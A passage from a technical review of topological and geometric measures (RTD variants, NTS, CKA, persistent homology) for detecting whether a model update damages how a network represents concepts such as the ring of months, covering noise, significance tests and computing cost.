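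Wang and Hu also define a full version, SRTD, which compares the minimum and the maximum with loops included. They prove that in the lite version the maximum contributes at least as much to the score as the minimum, and in the case of the swap it contributes the entire score.

### Normalized Topological Similarity

All these divergences are sums of bar lengths, so their values depend on the number of points and the size of the cloud. Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), also from Wang and Hu, avoids this by comparing ranks. It uses every pair of points that forms an edge in the spanning tree of either cloud. One version, NTS-E, ranks these pairs by distance before and after the update, then calculates Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The other, NTS-M, does the same but ranks the pairs by the scale at which the two points first belong to the same component. Both scores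 range from −1 to 1.

NTS does not work on the ideal ring because all the tree edges of the intact ring have the same length, 0.518, and so cannot be ranked. After the quarter turn, NTS-M and NTS-E should both equal 1 but are undefined. After the swap, NTS-M is still undefined, and NTS-E is between −0.27 and −0.36, depending on how the software breaks ties.

Real activations rarely have exact ties, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If the months are almost evenly spaced, small random shifts determine which neighbours are closest. Two intact rings with independent shifts would have an NTS-E close to 0, as if they were unrelated. NTS works better on point clouds whose gaps vary widely.

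### The three changes compared

| Measure | (a) Quarter turn | (b) March and September swap | (c) July at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck distance between H1 barcodes | 0 | 0 | 0.607 |
| *R* | 0 | 0.375 | 0.179 |
| CKA (1 means no change) | 1 | 0.556 | 0.927 |
| Representational similarity analysis (1 means no change) | 1 | 0.504 | 0.865 |
| RTD, average of both directions | 0 | 1.929 | 0.482 |
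| RTD-lite, each direction | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.482 |
| SRTD-lite | 0 | 2.276 | 0.482 |

These scores use unscaled distances. In practice, RTD and its variants first divide each distance matrix by its 0.9 quantile, the value that 90 per cent of the distances do not exceed. Here, the quantile is 1.932 before and after every change, so rescaling would divide all the divergences by 1.932 without changing their order.

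The barcode alone ranks the two kinds of damage in the opposite order from the paired measures. *R*, CKA, representational similarity analysis, RTD and SRTD-lite all respond to both kinds and rank the swap as worse. RTD-lite is the exception because it leaves out both the loops and the maximum.

Pairing the concepts solves the problem of the swap, with or without topology. *R* needs only a subtraction, and it separates the three changes as well as SRTD-lite does. A topological measure would justify the extra work if it responded less to harmless changes in geometry, but in at least one case it does not. If an update squeezes the ring to half its height, which is harmless when the next layer compensates, *R* is 0.288, CKA is 0.857 and SRTD-lite is 1.409. By all three measures, the squeeze is worse than July's move to the centre. After rescaling, SRTD-lite is still higher for the squeeze (0.628)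 than for July's move (0.250). Any threshold that detects July's move would therefore also flag the harmless squeeze.

### Artificial clouds and image networks

Both teams tested their measures on a cloud of 300 random points in a plane, which they split into 2 to 12 clusters around a circle. A good measure of difference from the original cloud should increase with the number of clusters. Tulchinskii and colleagues scored the trends with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. RTD scored 1.0, CKA 0.23 and RTD-lite −1.0.

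Tulchinskii and colleagues still regard RTD-lite as successful because its correlation, though it has the wrong sign, is as strong as RTD's in absolute value. They suggest that many clusters on a circle begin to resemble a single cluster again. The wrong sign is a serious fault in a damage detector, because the reported damage would shrink as the cloud broke into more pieces. Wang and Hu found the same reversed trend for RTD-lite when they ran the test, while SRTD, SRTD-lite and NTS all followed the expected trend. They conclude that a robust divergence needs the maximum.

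RTD-lite did better on concentric rings. Tulchinskii and colleagues spread 500 points over one to five rings and compared each arrangement with the five-ring one. RTD and RTD-lite both scored 0.8, while CKA scored −0.2. But these tests, like the ones with clusters, are about how a cloud divides into pieces, so they don't show whether a measure can detect that points have lost their order along a ring.

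Wang and Hu then trained ten small image networks that differed only in their random seeds, and compared their eight layers on 5,000 images. Averaged over all 45 pairs of networks, CKA, representational similarity analysis and NTS gave sensible results: layers at similar depths were the most alike. SRTD-lite's results were irregular, and the first layer could appear closer to the last layer than a middle layer did. They attribute this to the lack of normalisation and the rough rescaling by the 0.9 quantile.

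NTS and SRTD-lite, but not CKA, showed a sharp change at the final pooling layer, where the network averages each feature over the whole image. Wang and Hu call this a functional shift that geometric measures miss, but they inferred it from the network's design and did not measure any change in what the network could do. In a similar experiment, Tulchinskii and colleagues matched corresponding layers across networks with different random starts. They identified the right layer 98 per cent of the time with RTD and RTD-lite and 96 per cent with CKA, so using topology made little difference.

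Tulchinskii and colleagues came closer to a test for damage in their experiment on graph neural networks, which process data as nodes and links. They altered the links at rates from 5 to 25 per cent and compared the activations with those for the original data. RTD-lite and the other measures, including CKA, generally rose with the networks' error rate. This shows that RTD-lite can respond to a real loss of performance, but not that it does so better than simpler measures.

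### Seventeen language models

In their largest test, Wang and Hu gave 17 language models 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 6. Most pairs of models outside the Llama family had a CKA above 0.8, so CKA made it hard to tell apart families such as Qwen, Mistral and InternLM. The NTS scores were more spread out.

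One of the 17 models is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model, a process called distillation. Its similarity to the Qwen2.5 family it came from was very high under NTS-E but surprisingly low under CKA. Wang and Hu conclude that distillation can rearrange the geometry of a model's activations while leaving the order of mergers largely intact.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from a single pair of models, and Wang and Hu picked layer 6 because it separated the models best. They also standardised each dimension of the activations before computing NTS. Without this step, the NTS scores were unexpectedly low, especially for the Llama models. They describe the standardisation only for NTS, so some of the gap between NTS and CKA may come from preprocessing.

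SRTD-lite contradicted NTS. Its score was 80 for the distilled model and its parent, but 47 for InternLM2.5 and Mistral, which are unrelated. Wang and Hu argue that a few very long bars can dominate the total, and a single bar did so in a test on another dataset, StereoSet. But the three longest bars for the distilled pair add up to only 1.755, about 2 per cent of the total, so many ordinary bars must have contributed to the high score, and removing outliers would not correct it.

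The individual bars may be more useful than their sum, because each one corresponds to a specific pair of inputs. The longest bar for the distilled pair, at 0.602, involves two questions about whom it is illegal to marry, one about Canada and one about the UK. Both have the answer "Parents or grandparents." After an update, a developer could check whether the model still handles the inputs behind the ten longest bars correctly.

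Recognising a model's parent is also a different task from detecting damage, because a measure for tracing origin should ignore the effects of later training, while a damage detector has to respond to some of them. The high NTS between the distilled model and its parent could mean that the model kept its relational structure, or that NTS did not detect the loss. Wang and Hu did not test which relations the distilled model had lost, so their result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

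Tulchinskii and colleagues used RTD-lite to compare LLaMA2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 ordinary texts and 1,000 dialogues, treating the tokens of each as a point cloud. Scores for texts and dialogues were similar in the lower half of the model, began to diverge above layer 15, and differed by more than two standard deviations from layer 24 onward. The researchers take this as support for the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers. However, the gap shows only that the representations of texts and dialogues changed by different amounts. Part of the gap could also come from length, since the texts averaged 320 tokens and the dialogues 181, and RTD-lite adds up n − 1 bars for n tokens.

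This dependence on size makes it hard to set a single threshold for RTD or its variants. The score for twelve months can't be compared with the score for seven weekdays. Without rescaling, a swap on a ring of radius 2 scores 4.551 instead of 2.276, so a layer with larger activations would appear more damaged. Rescaling by the 0.9 quantile removes this effect when the whole cloud grows evenly, but not when one part grows more than another, as in the squeezed ring.

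### An independent benchmark

*ReSi* compares 24 measures on six tests, using networks for text, images and graphs. The topological measures are RTD and the older IMD, which does not use the pairing. The benchmark also includes CKA, representational similarity analysis and the numerator of *R*, ‖*D*₁ − *D*₀‖. Overall, the topological measures did worse than measures that align the clouds, compare their similarity matrices or compare nearest neighbours. No measure was best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

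The paper gives detailed results for BERT on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect:

| Test | RTD | CKA | Numerator of *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Tracks differences in output probabilities | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Separates models by how many training labels were random | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
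| Separates models by their reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Separates models by the amount of altered text in training | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Rates nearby layers as more similar | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

RTD does clearly better than CKA only on accuracy, where neither score is statistically significant. The random-label result is especially relevant to damage, because training on random labels does little to teach a model how the sentences relate to one another. The plain difference between distance matrices separated the random-label models far better than RTD did. RTD did much better on images. With the image network ResNet18, both RTD and CKA separated the models perfectly on random labels and shortcuts.

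The benchmark also weakens an earlier claim about RTD. Ballester and colleagues describe experiments in which RTD between trained image networks correlated well with how often the networks' predictions disagreed, and they call for more work on the relationship. In the detailed *ReSi* results, RTD's correlation with differences in output probabilities is 0.33 for BERT, −0.18 for ResNet18 and −0.14 for a graph network. Only the BERT correlation is statistically significant.

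These results may not apply to updates. Except in its layer test, *ReSi* compares the final hidden layers of separately trained or fine-tuned models, which can differ throughout. An update starts from a single trained model and may damage only a dozen concepts in one middle layer. *ReSi* also doesn't include SRTD-lite or NTS, so its results don't show whether adding the maximum, or replacing lengths with ranks, would have closed the gap with CKA.

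## Noise, high dimension and false loops

So far, we have given each month one exact position. In a real model, the position depends on the sentence around the month, and averaging over a limited number of sentences leaves some of that variation. The stability theorem that leads many researchers to trust persistent homology with noisy data guarantees very little when noise affects thousands of dimensions at once.

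### The stability theorem

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2007), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved that small changes in a function cause only small changes in its barcode. For a growing complex, the function gives the scale at which each piece appears. *Time-inhomogeneous diffusion geometry and topology* (2022) restates the result as an upper bound, where the distance between two barcodes is at most the distance between the functions that produce them.

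The pieces of a Vietoris-Rips complex appear at scales set by the pairwise distances between points, so when the points move, the bottleneck distance between the old and new barcodes is at most the largest change in any pairwise distance. If each point moves by at most δ, each pairwise distance changes by at most 2δ, because both points can move. So each end of a bar moves by at most 2δ, although bars of length 4δ or less may appear or vanish.

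Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give a version that doesn't need the points to be paired in advance. Their bound is tight and equals twice the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which is the largest change in distance between points under the matching of the two clouds that makes this change as small as possible.

The loop of months has a persistence of 1.214, so it is certain to survive if no month moves by more than 0.30. Moving July to the centre changes its distance from January the most, from 2 to 1. The theorem's bound on the change in the barcode is therefore 1, and the actual bottleneck distance for H1 is 0.607.

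Stability also limits which changes a detector can detect. If an update moves the point for July by 0.1, no bar end can move by more than 0.2, even if the model depends heavily on July's exact position.

### Distances in 4,096 dimensions

Activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have 4,096 coordinates. Suppose each coordinate contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.05, on the scale where the ring has radius 1. The noise then moves each point by about 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2, which is more than the ring's diameter of 2. With δ = 3.2, the theorem allows the bar ends to move by up to 6.4, so it guarantees nothing about the loop. To keep δ below 0.30, σ would have to be under 0.005.

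We can calculate what happens to the distances. Take two months that are a distance *d* apart, in *D* dimensions. After the noise, the difference between them is the old difference plus the difference between two noise vectors. When we square its length, the cross term averages to zero, and each coordinate adds 2σ² on average, σ² from each month. The typical noisy distance is therefore

√(*d*² + 2σ²*D*).

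Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) derive this expected value and the variance around it in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*. When noise dominates, their variance formula gives each distance a standard deviation of about σ, regardless of the number of dimensions.

For the ring of months in 4,096 dimensions, the typical distances give the following bars:

| Noise per coordinate | Birth | Death | Death divided by birth | Persistence | Random spread of a distance |
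|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.518 | 1.732 | 3.35 | 1.214 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.688 | 1.790 | 2.60 | 1.103 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 4.555 | 4.846 | 1.06 | 0.291 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 9.066 | 9.215 | 1.02 | 0.149 | 0.10 |

The real bars would usually be a little shorter, because random variation makes some links between neighbours longer than others, so the bars are born later.

The ring may still be recoverable at a ratio of 1.06. On average, the noise adds the same amount, 2σ²*D*, to every squared distance. This doesn't change their order, so the complex goes through the same stages at larger values of ε. If σ is known, subtracting this amount recovers the original scale. The random spread around this average is the problem, because it changes the order. At σ = 0.05 the loop is nearly six times as long as the spread, but at σ = 0.1 it is only one and a half times as long.

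The subtraction assumes that every month is equally noisy. If an update doubled the noise in July alone from 0.05 to 0.1, July's typical distance from June would rise from 4.56 to 7.17. July would appear to have left the ring, although its average position had not changed.

Noise also reduces the contrast of paired measures. At σ = 0.05, the distortion *R* falls from 0.375 to about 0.035 for the swap of March and September, and from 0.179 to about 0.022 for July at the centre. Two independent measurements of an undamaged ring give an *R* of about 0.016. A developer can lower this baseline by using the same sentences before and after the update, because both clouds then share much of the noise.

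The simplest remedy is to average over more sentences. A hundred times as many sentences cut the noise from 0.05 to 0.005, which brings the ratio of death to birth back to 2.60. Using the same sentences for every month also helps, since Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text mostly moves all the weekdays together. However, averaging hides damage that depends on context. If an update sends July to the centre in one sentence out of ten, July's mean moves only a tenth of the way.

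### A noisy circle in 50 dimensions

Averaging is not possible when every point is a separate prompt. Damrich and colleagues studied that case with 1,000 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. They placed the circle in 2 to 50 dimensions and added Gaussian noise of up to 0.35 per coordinate.

One study found that noise obscures a loop in different ways in low and high dimensions. In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle, so the loop dies early, while its birth hardly changes. In 20 dimensions, noise delays the birth. In 50 dimensions, both birth and death come later, and the true loop is lost among many short false ones. The middle of the circle is empty in that case, but all the distances between points are too similar for the hole to be detected.

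To compare methods, they used a detection score of (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₁, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the lengths of the two longest H1 bars. A score near 1 means one loop stands out. They set the score to 0 if no loop's death was at least 1.25 times its birth. The months at σ = 0.05 would fail that rule, with a ratio of 1.06, even though the twelve points might still show the loop.

They tried twelve alternatives to straight-line distance. On the circle in 50 dimensions, the main ones did as follows:

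| Distance | Result as the noise increased |
|---|---|
| Straight-line | Score reached 0 at about σ = 0.2 |
| Fermat distance, which penalises long steps between points | No real difference from straight-line |
| Distance-to-measure, designed for outliers | Score fell to 0 at about σ = 0.15 |
| Shortest path through a nearest-neighbour graph | Modest improvement |
| Straight-line distance in a two-dimensional UMAP or t-SNE map | Very good |
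| Effective resistance and diffusion distance | Almost perfect up to σ = 0.3 |

The modest result for shortest paths matters because distance along the ring best matched the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. That distance may be the right one in principle and still be hard to estimate from noisy points. The two-dimensional maps can't contain a cavity, and UMAP also broke some noiseless shapes apart.

Damrich and colleagues report each method's results at its best setting, which can only be chosen by knowing the right answer. This doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because they tried 24 settings for distance-to-measure, four for diffusion distance and only two for effective resistance.

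### Effective resistance and diffusion distance

Both successful distances start from a graph that links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours. The graph keeps only which points are close to each other and discards the distances between them, which noise has made nearly equal.

Effective resistance treats every link as a one-ohm resistor and measures the resistance between two points. Current flows along all available routes, so two points with many routes between them are close. In large graphs, this plain version ends up depending almost entirely on how many neighbours each point has. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a corrected version,

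*r*ᵢⱼ − 1/*n*ᵢ − 1/*n*ⱼ + 2*a*ᵢⱼ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ),

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the plain resistance, *n*ᵢ is the number of neighbours of point *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the two points have a link and 0 otherwise.

Two points are close in diffusion distance if walkers that start at them and follow random links for *t* steps are likely to end up in the same places. Corrected effective resistance is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared diffusion distances over all values of *t* in half-steps, except the two smallest.

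With *k* = 2, the noiseless months form a ring of twelve resistors. The uncorrected resistance between months *j* steps apart is *j*(12 − *j*)/12. After the correction, the loop is born at 0.417 and dies at 1.667, a death-to-birth ratio of 4, compared with 3.35 for straight-line distance.

Effective resistance has an advantage over shortest paths because it uses every route between two points. One false link across the ring creates a shortcut for shortest paths, but it carries only part of the current and few random walkers cross it. Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to the graph of a noisy circle with 1,000 points, which severely changed the shortest paths but hardly affected effective resistance.

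This robustness also makes the method miss some damage. Suppose July moves 90 per cent of the way to the centre. June and August are still its two nearest neighbours, and July is still one of theirs, so the graph with *k* = 2 is unchanged, and so is the barcode computed from effective resistance. With straight-line distance, the loop's persistence falls from 1.214 to 0.173, a drop that any detector should catch.

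A graph of twelve points also has little redundancy. At σ = 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions, a month two steps away will look closer than a true neighbour about one time in ten. The benchmark's settings, *k* = 15 and *k* = 100, can't be used with twelve months because each month has only eleven possible neighbours. Dense sampling also mattered in the benchmark. On a torus with 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than straight-line distance and diffusion distance did poorly, but with more points, effective resistance and diffusion distance both did better than the other methods.

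The approach worked when Damrich and colleagues tested it on gene activity in single cells, using six datasets with known cycles, such as cell division. The graph-based spectral methods had higher detection scores on all six. In a dataset on the malaria parasite, which has two life cycles, effective resistance and diffusion distance both found the two loops with a score above 0.9, while correlation distance did not find them. However, some methods produced long-lasting loops that looked wrong when the researchers inspected the points in them, so a high score alone was not enough to show that a loop was real.

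They suggest using these distances on neural network activations, but have not tested this or proved that the distances overcome high-dimensional noise. In an extension to 5,000 dimensions, the spectral methods worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as straight-line distance before they also failed.

### Principal component analysis

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) give the theory for a small, fixed number of points as the number of dimensions grows. They assume that the true shape occupies only *s* dimensions and that noise affects every dimension. The points then approach the corners of a regular simplex, where every pair is equally far apart. All the simplex's edges and triangles appear at the same ε, so it has no loops.

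The bottleneck distance between the true and noisy H1 barcodes provably stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. This bound offers limited reassurance because it holds mostly because leaving short bars unmatched adds little to the distance, even as the noisy loops move to ever larger scales, far from the true ones. The distance grows without limit for H0, and also for H1 with the Čech complex.

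They propose normalised principal component analysis (PCA) as a remedy. Ordinary PCA keeps only the directions in which a cloud varies most. The normalised version also rescales these directions so that the cloud varies equally along each.

With twelve months and σ = 0.05, PCA should work well. The ring contributes 6 to the sum of squares along each of its two axes, and the noise contributes roughly 9 to 11 along each of the eleven directions that twelve centred points can span. The sums along the ring's two axes therefore reach about 16 and stand out. At σ = 0.2, the noise contributes roughly 147 to 181 per direction, so the ring's extra 6 makes no visible difference.

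Hiraoka and colleagues prove that normalised PCA keeps the barcode from drifting as the number of dimensions grows. But they also find that the projected distances no longer retain information about the original distances. In that limit, the average squared distance between two points is 2*s*, where *s* is the number of components kept, whatever shape the points originally formed. A detector would then produce a stable barcode whether the ring was intact, broken or absent.

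PCA also requires choosing the number of components, *s*, and for real activations nobody knows the right value. Damrich and colleagues found that too many components retained noise, while fewer than the true dimension removed part of the shape. Normalising brought no consistent benefit. PCA was about as good as effective resistance on the circle, but worse on two linked circles and on a circle squeezed almost into a figure of eight. The months are a harder case than the ideal ring suggests. Karkada and colleagues found that the real loop bends well out of a single plane, so keeping only two components would flatten it.

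PCA can remove damage along with the noise if the damage lies outside the directions it keeps. If July moves one unit straight out of the ring's plane, its distance from June rises from 0.518 to 1.126, but after ordinary PCA with two components the distance is only 0.593. Normalising turns a ring squeezed to half its height back into a circle. This helps damage detection ignore a squeeze that is harmless, but it would also hide one for which the next layer had not compensated.

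### Outliers

Outliers, such as an extra point at the centre of the ring, are a different problem from noise in every coordinate. Distance-to-measure reduces the influence of such points by making isolated points join the complex late. For each point *i*, it computes *m*ᵢ, the root mean square distance to the *k* nearest neighbours. In one version, two points at distance *d* then join at

(*m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ + *d*)/2,

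provided that *d* is larger than the difference between *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ.

With *k* = 2, every month on the intact ring has *m* = 0.518, and the loop runs from 0.776 to 1.384, a persistence of 0.607. An extra point at the centre has *m* = 1 and joins the months at 1.259. This reduces the persistence to 0.482, which is 79 per cent of its original value, compared with 40 per cent under straight-line distance.

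Damrich and colleagues added 50, 100 or 200 outliers to their 1,000-point circle. In two dimensions, 50 outliers lowered the score for straight-line distance, while distance-to-measure still had a top score with 200. In 50 dimensions, the outliers made little difference to either method, because random points in such a large space rarely land in the middle of the circle. Both methods failed when there was noise in every coordinate. Only effective resistance handled the combination of outliers and high-dimensional noise well.

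Unlike those outliers, a misplaced concept might not be random. A word whose activation is close to the average of the months lies near the centre of the ring in any number of dimensions. Removing it is reasonable if it was never a month, but the same correction can hide real damage. If an update moved 50 of 1,050 points from the circle to its middle and left the other 1,000 evenly spaced, distance-to-measure would probably still show an intact loop. The risk is lower on the small ring, where moving July to the centre still cuts the persistence from 0.607 to 0.088, mainly because it leaves a gap.

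### Telling a loop from chance

Pure noise also produces loops, sometimes many. A Gaussian cloud matched to language-model activations had 238. A long bar is therefore evidence of structure only if noise rarely produces bars that long.

A wide gap between the longest bar and the rest does not reliably indicate a real loop. Damrich and colleagues tried counting every bar above the widest gap as real. With Fermat distance at σ = 0.3, this rule found exactly one loop, the correct number, in nine of ten trials. But all nine barcodes looked like noise, and in eight of them the loop with the longest bar clearly did not follow the circle.

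A better test compares the barcode with those of random clouds. The researcher generates, say, 999 clouds with the same number of points and the same variance in each direction, but no ring, and records the longest loop in each. These lengths form a null distribution, which shows how long the longest loop tends to be by chance. If *b* of the 999 random clouds have a loop at least as long as the longest loop in the real data, the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/1,000. Using the longest loop in each cloud accounts for the greater chance of finding a long loop in a barcode with many bars.

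The random clouds need the same variances as the data because, in 4,096 dimensions, a flat cloud has longer loops than a round one, whether or not it has a hole. If the random clouds were equally wide in all directions, almost any flat arrangement of months would pass the test. Matching the variances makes weak loops hard to confirm, since twelve random points in a plane sometimes form a fairly long loop by chance.

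Running many tests also requires many random clouds. With 3,200 tests per update, dividing a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm equally among them means each needs a *p*-value of about 0.000016. A test needs at least 63,999 random clouds to reach that level, and a threshold this strict would miss most small damage.

The bootstrap estimates how much the barcode would change with a different sample of data. It draws a new sample of the same size from the existing points, with replacement, and measures the bottleneck distance between the new barcode and the original. After many repetitions, *c* is the 95th percentile of these distances, and the confidence set contains every barcode within *c* of the original. A loop counts as significant if its persistence is greater than 2*c*, because a barcode without that loop would then lie outside the set.

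For the months, the researcher should resample the sentences and recompute each month's mean, because other sentences could have been chosen. Resampling the months themselves makes no sense, because twelve months drawn with replacement include only about eight different ones, which usually breaks the ring.

High dimension biases the bootstrap. The original means already contain noise, and resampling adds about as much again. At σ = 0.05, the typical birth of the loop moves from 4.555 to 6.421, so the bootstrap barcodes are centred in the wrong place. Damrich and colleagues note that the bootstrap is error-prone in high dimensions and that repeated points reduce the effective sample size. Estimating the underlying distribution first and sampling from it would require far too much data.

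They also tested cycle matching, which looks for loops that reappear in resampled data. With straight-line distance in 50 dimensions, it did not reliably find the true loop when the noise level σ was above 0.1. At σ = 0.2, the true loop reappeared in none of three resamples, and at σ = 0.35, a false loop reappeared in all three. With diffusion distance, the most consistent loop was always the true one. Checking whether loops reappear across resamples helps only if the distance measure already reveals the right structure.

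A test for a loop is not enough to detect damage, because a loop's *p*-value can cross the usual threshold of 0.05, for example by rising from 0.04 to 0.06, even if an update has hardly changed the model. The appropriate null distribution comes from comparing the unmodified model with itself. A developer can measure the months with one set of sentences, measure them again with another, and record the bottleneck distance, *R* or SRTD-lite between the two results. If the score for the update exceeds all of 20 such scores from separate sets of sentences, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 21. This estimate would not hold for overlapping sets, because their scores are not independent.

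This threshold covers only measurement noise. Fine-tuning also involves chance, for example in the order of the training data, so one damaged model doesn't show that the procedure usually causes damage. To show that, the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning with new random seeds and measure each result. A small number of runs limits what can be detected here too. Damrich and colleagues used three seeds for most of their scores, but their results with the all-or-nothing gap rule varied widely even with ten.

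## Computing cost and sampling in large models

Repeating a measurement, whether with new sentences or a new training run, takes computing time. This time is trivial for the twelve months of the year, but it grows quickly with the number of points, and a faster measurement may sample the wrong points.

### Running the model, distances and barcode

Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token. Running 4,096 prompts of 100 tokens each through a model with 8 billion weights therefore takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. A single run produces the activations for every layer and token, so reading 32 layers takes no more model computation than reading one.

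The work of computing distances grows with the square of the number of points and in proportion to the width of the activations. For 4,096 points, there are 8.4 million pairs. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, computing the distances means adding up 34 billion squared differences for each layer, which is about as much work as running the model on six tokens.

The barcode computation starts from the finished table of distances, so the size of the model no longer matters. Going from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3 70B makes running the model about nine times as expensive and doubles the cost of the distances, because the activations are twice as wide. The barcode problem stays the same size. What matters there is the number of points, because any three of them can form a triangle:

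| Points | Possible edges | Possible triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 |
| 250 | 31,125 | 2.6 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion |
| 62,000 | 1.9 billion | 40 trillion |

### How Ripser avoids most of the triangles

The standard algorithm for H1 builds a table with a row for each edge and a column for each triangle, both in order of appearance, and puts a 1 wherever the edge is a side of the triangle. It then adds columns together, with 1 + 1 = 0, until no two columns have their lowest 1 in the same row. Each remaining lowest 1 pairs an edge that closes a loop with the triangle that fills it, and each pair gives one bar. In the worst case, the running time grows with the cube of the number of edges and triangles.

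Most of these pairs are of no interest. On the ring of months, 11 of the 66 edges merge components, and each of the other 55 closes a loop. Triangles fill 54 of these loops at the same ε at which the loops appear, so their bars have length zero. The remaining loop is the ring itself.

*Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes a program that looks for apparent pairs. Each consists of an edge and a triangle, where the edge is the last side of the triangle to appear and the triangle is the first to contain that edge. The program can recognise such a pair from the distances alone, without adding any columns. In a test cloud of 2,000 points, all but 576 of the 1,386,646 pairs were apparent, and those 576 were exactly the loops with a length above zero.

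Ripser also swaps the table's rows and columns, using a method called cohomology that gives the same barcode. The columns then stand for edges, so 4,096 points need at most 8.4 million columns instead of 11.4 billion. The program skips columns that earlier steps have settled and recomputes the others when it needs them instead of storing them. Bauer introduced recomputing columns to save memory and found that it also saved time, because fetching numbers from memory is slower than recalculating them.

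Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*, moved the search for apparent pairs to a graphics processor (GPU), which can check thousands of candidates at once. In a computation of both loops and cavities for 1,000 points, this search left 34,054 of 166,167,000 pairs for the slower column additions. Across six datasets, their program, Ripser++, ran 5.5 to 31 times as fast as Ripser.

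Computing cavities takes much more memory than computing loops, because the columns then represent triangles. At 8 bytes per column, a cloud of 4,096 points needs up to 67 megabytes for loops and 92 gigabytes for cavities. The GPU that Zhang and colleagues used had 32 gigabytes. Detecting a ring of months requires only loops (H1), but detecting spheres as well would require much smaller clouds.

### The cost of paired measures

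RTD takes more computation than an ordinary barcode of the same data because it uses two copies of every point, plus one extra point. For 1,000 inputs, that makes 2,001 points and 1.3 billion possible triangles, about eight times as many triangles as for the ordinary barcode. The usual RTD score also requires computing a barcode in each direction.

Wang and Hu report that RTD would have taken several days even with 1,000 samples, so they used 500. That estimate probably covers their whole experiment. Comparing each of the eight layers in one network with each of the eight in another, for 45 pairs of networks, takes 2,880 comparisons, so each one would take a few minutes.

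The cheaper measures need only minimum spanning trees, so their cost grows with the square of the number of points. Tulchinskii and colleagues timed RTD-lite on 50,000 images, where RTD ran out of GPU memory. These are some of the measured costs, from different machines:

| Computation | Points | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, Ripser | 2,000 | 2.4 seconds | 97 MB |
| Loops, Eirene (a rival program) | 2,000 | 95 seconds | 8.0 GB |
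| Loops and cavities, Ripser | 1,000 | 49 seconds | 5.8 GB |
| Loops and cavities, Ripser++ | 1,000 | 5.8 seconds | 8.8 GB on the GPU, 3.8 GB elsewhere |
| RTD-lite | 50,000 | 3.75 minutes | – |
| CKA | 50,000 | 36 minutes | – |

Tulchinskii and colleagues' comparison of RTD-lite with CKA is probably too favourable to RTD-lite. They state that the computation CKA requires grows with the cube of the number of points, but linear CKA needs only dot products and a sum over pairs, so a better implementation should avoid the cubic term. They also found CKA fast on small samples.

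Wang and Hu ran their own benchmark on 5,000 to 30,000 samples from a small image network. NTS-E was the fastest, followed by SRTD-lite, which needs two spanning trees, and RTD-lite, which needs three. NTS-E also skips the rescaling step and holds two full tables of distances in memory instead of three. With 30,000 points and 4 bytes per distance, two tables take 7.2 gigabytes and three take 10.8.

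Including loops is practical when the point clouds are small. Wang and Hu trained an image-compression network on batches of 256, with each divergence in turn as part of the training objective. Training took 1,183 seconds with SRTD-lite, 1,498 with RTD-lite, 3,494 with the full SRTD and 7,209 with RTD. Including loops therefore roughly tripled the training time for the symmetric version. For a group of twelve concepts, loops need not be left out to save time.

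Some researchers leave out loops for other reasons. Athreya and Rosen use only H0 because they want to know how well a network separates classes, and they treat a ring within one class as a separate matter. But a detector has to check the ring when it examines how a model represents the months.

### What subsampling and landmarks lose

Fay and colleagues had more than 62,000 examples and could not compute a single barcode for the full set, so they drew 64 random subsamples of 4,096 activations for each layer and condition and ran Ripser++ on each one. With five layers and two conditions, this makes 640 barcodes per model. They did this for six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, which shows that the method can be used on large models.

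Malhotra and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned and analysed four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a single Apple M3 Max workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. They drew 64 subsamples of 160 points from each 250-point cloud.

Subsampling has theoretical support, because under mild assumptions the barcodes of random subsamples converge on that of the whole population as the subsamples grow. Fay and colleagues checked this in the middle layer of Mistral 7B, where the distances between their barcode summaries settled once the subsamples reached around 500 to 1,500 points. Using 1,500 points instead of 4,096 would have cut the number of triangles to about a twentieth and saved them a lot of computation.

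But a summary that settles this early describes the bulk of the cloud. If the 62,000 examples included each month once, a subsample of 4,096 would contain fewer than one month on average. Even in a cloud of 250 points, a random subsample of 160 would have only about a 1 in 250 chance of containing all twelve months. Random subsampling is therefore suitable for detecting changes that affect most of the points, but it is a poor way to look for damage to a few concepts.

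More subsamples do not make up for too few prompts, because the subsamples overlap. Two subsamples of 160 from the same 250 points share about 102 points on average. Malhotra and colleagues found that treating their 64 subsamples as independent greatly exaggerated the statistical significance, so they averaged the 64 results into one.

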